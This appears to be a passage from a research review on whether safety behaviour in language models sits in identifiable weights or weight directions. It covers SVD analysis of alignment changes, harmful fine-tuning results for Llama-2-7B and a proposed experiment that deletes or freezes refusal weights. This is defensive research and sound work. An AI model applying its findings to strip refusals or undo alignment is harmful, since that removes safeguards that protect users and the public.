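If individual weights are too fine a unit, a set of directions might still form a stable region. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a set in the changes that training makes to the weights. Removing the main directions of safety training did not selectively remove harm. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only those directions.

They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this change. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on harmful answers and on mathematics problems, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along the top-ranked alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, this should preserve much of the effect of harmful training but little of the effect of mathematics training. The table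 shows results for Llama-2-7B when they kept half of the directions. GPT-4o mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| | Harmfulness after harmful training | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.74 | 0.20 |
| Random half of the directions | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| Top half of the directions | 2.61 | 0.26 |
| All directions | 3.41 | 0.30 |

The top directions increased both harmfulness and accuracy more than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which a model is most sensitive to any training. That seems broadly right, but the effect was usually stronger for harmfulness. The top half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 21% for a random half, while the figures for mathematics were 60% and 50%. The top half's advantage was also larger for harmfulness on three of the other four models, though only slightly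 on one of them. So these directions may be somewhat specific to safety, but not nearly enough for a defence that works by removing them.

They also measured how much the main directions of different parameter changes overlap. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own directions, these two changes should share them. But harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. This may be partly because both runs started from the same aligned model and used the same settings. That can't be the whole explanation, because in models trained only for safety, the safety change overlapped more with mathematics training than with harmful training. A model trained with DPO gave the same findings, and no single layer tested separated safety from general learning.

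These experiments can rule out a large, distinct safety subspace more convincingly than they can rule out a small set of safety-critical weights. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the weights moved along them. A few thousand scattered weights could determine whether a model refuses and still contribute almost nothing to the top directions.

### Overlap tests and functional tests

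The low overlap may not contradict B-TAP's results, in which pruning for one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other types. Li and colleagues studied refusal weights and Orgad and colleagues studied harmful-generation weights, and one kind could be stable while the other is not. Li and colleagues also compared lists of weights without deleting any, whereas the B-TAP results come from deleting weights and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards.

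Orgad and colleagues also compared lists, and found that those for different types of harm overlapped more with each other than with the list for trivia questions. However, all their harmful requests for selecting weights came from AdvBench, and each model wrote its own answers, so their datasets were more alike than Li and colleagues' two sources. Nobody seems to have checked whether B-TAP selects the same weights when the requests come from another collection.

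One experiment could settle most of this. Take two collections of harmful requests from different sources, A and B, and use each to select refusal weights. Then delete either the weights that both selections contain or the same number of weights that only A's selection contains, and measure refusals on new requests from both sources. The possible explanations predict different results:

| | Delete shared weights | Delete weights found only with A |
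|---|---|---|
| There is a stable core | refusals fall on both | little change |
| Different weights have the same effect | refusals fall on both | refusals fall on both |
| Each dataset has its own weights | little change | refusals fall on A only |

The experimenters would need to remove utility weights first and check that the model still writes coherent text, since a broken model doesn't refuse either. Running the same test on harmful-generation weights, with harmful answers as the outcome, would show whether the two kinds of weights differ in stability. To test whether freezing can work, they could freeze the shared weights, fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and compare the result with that of freezing an equal number of weights found only with A.
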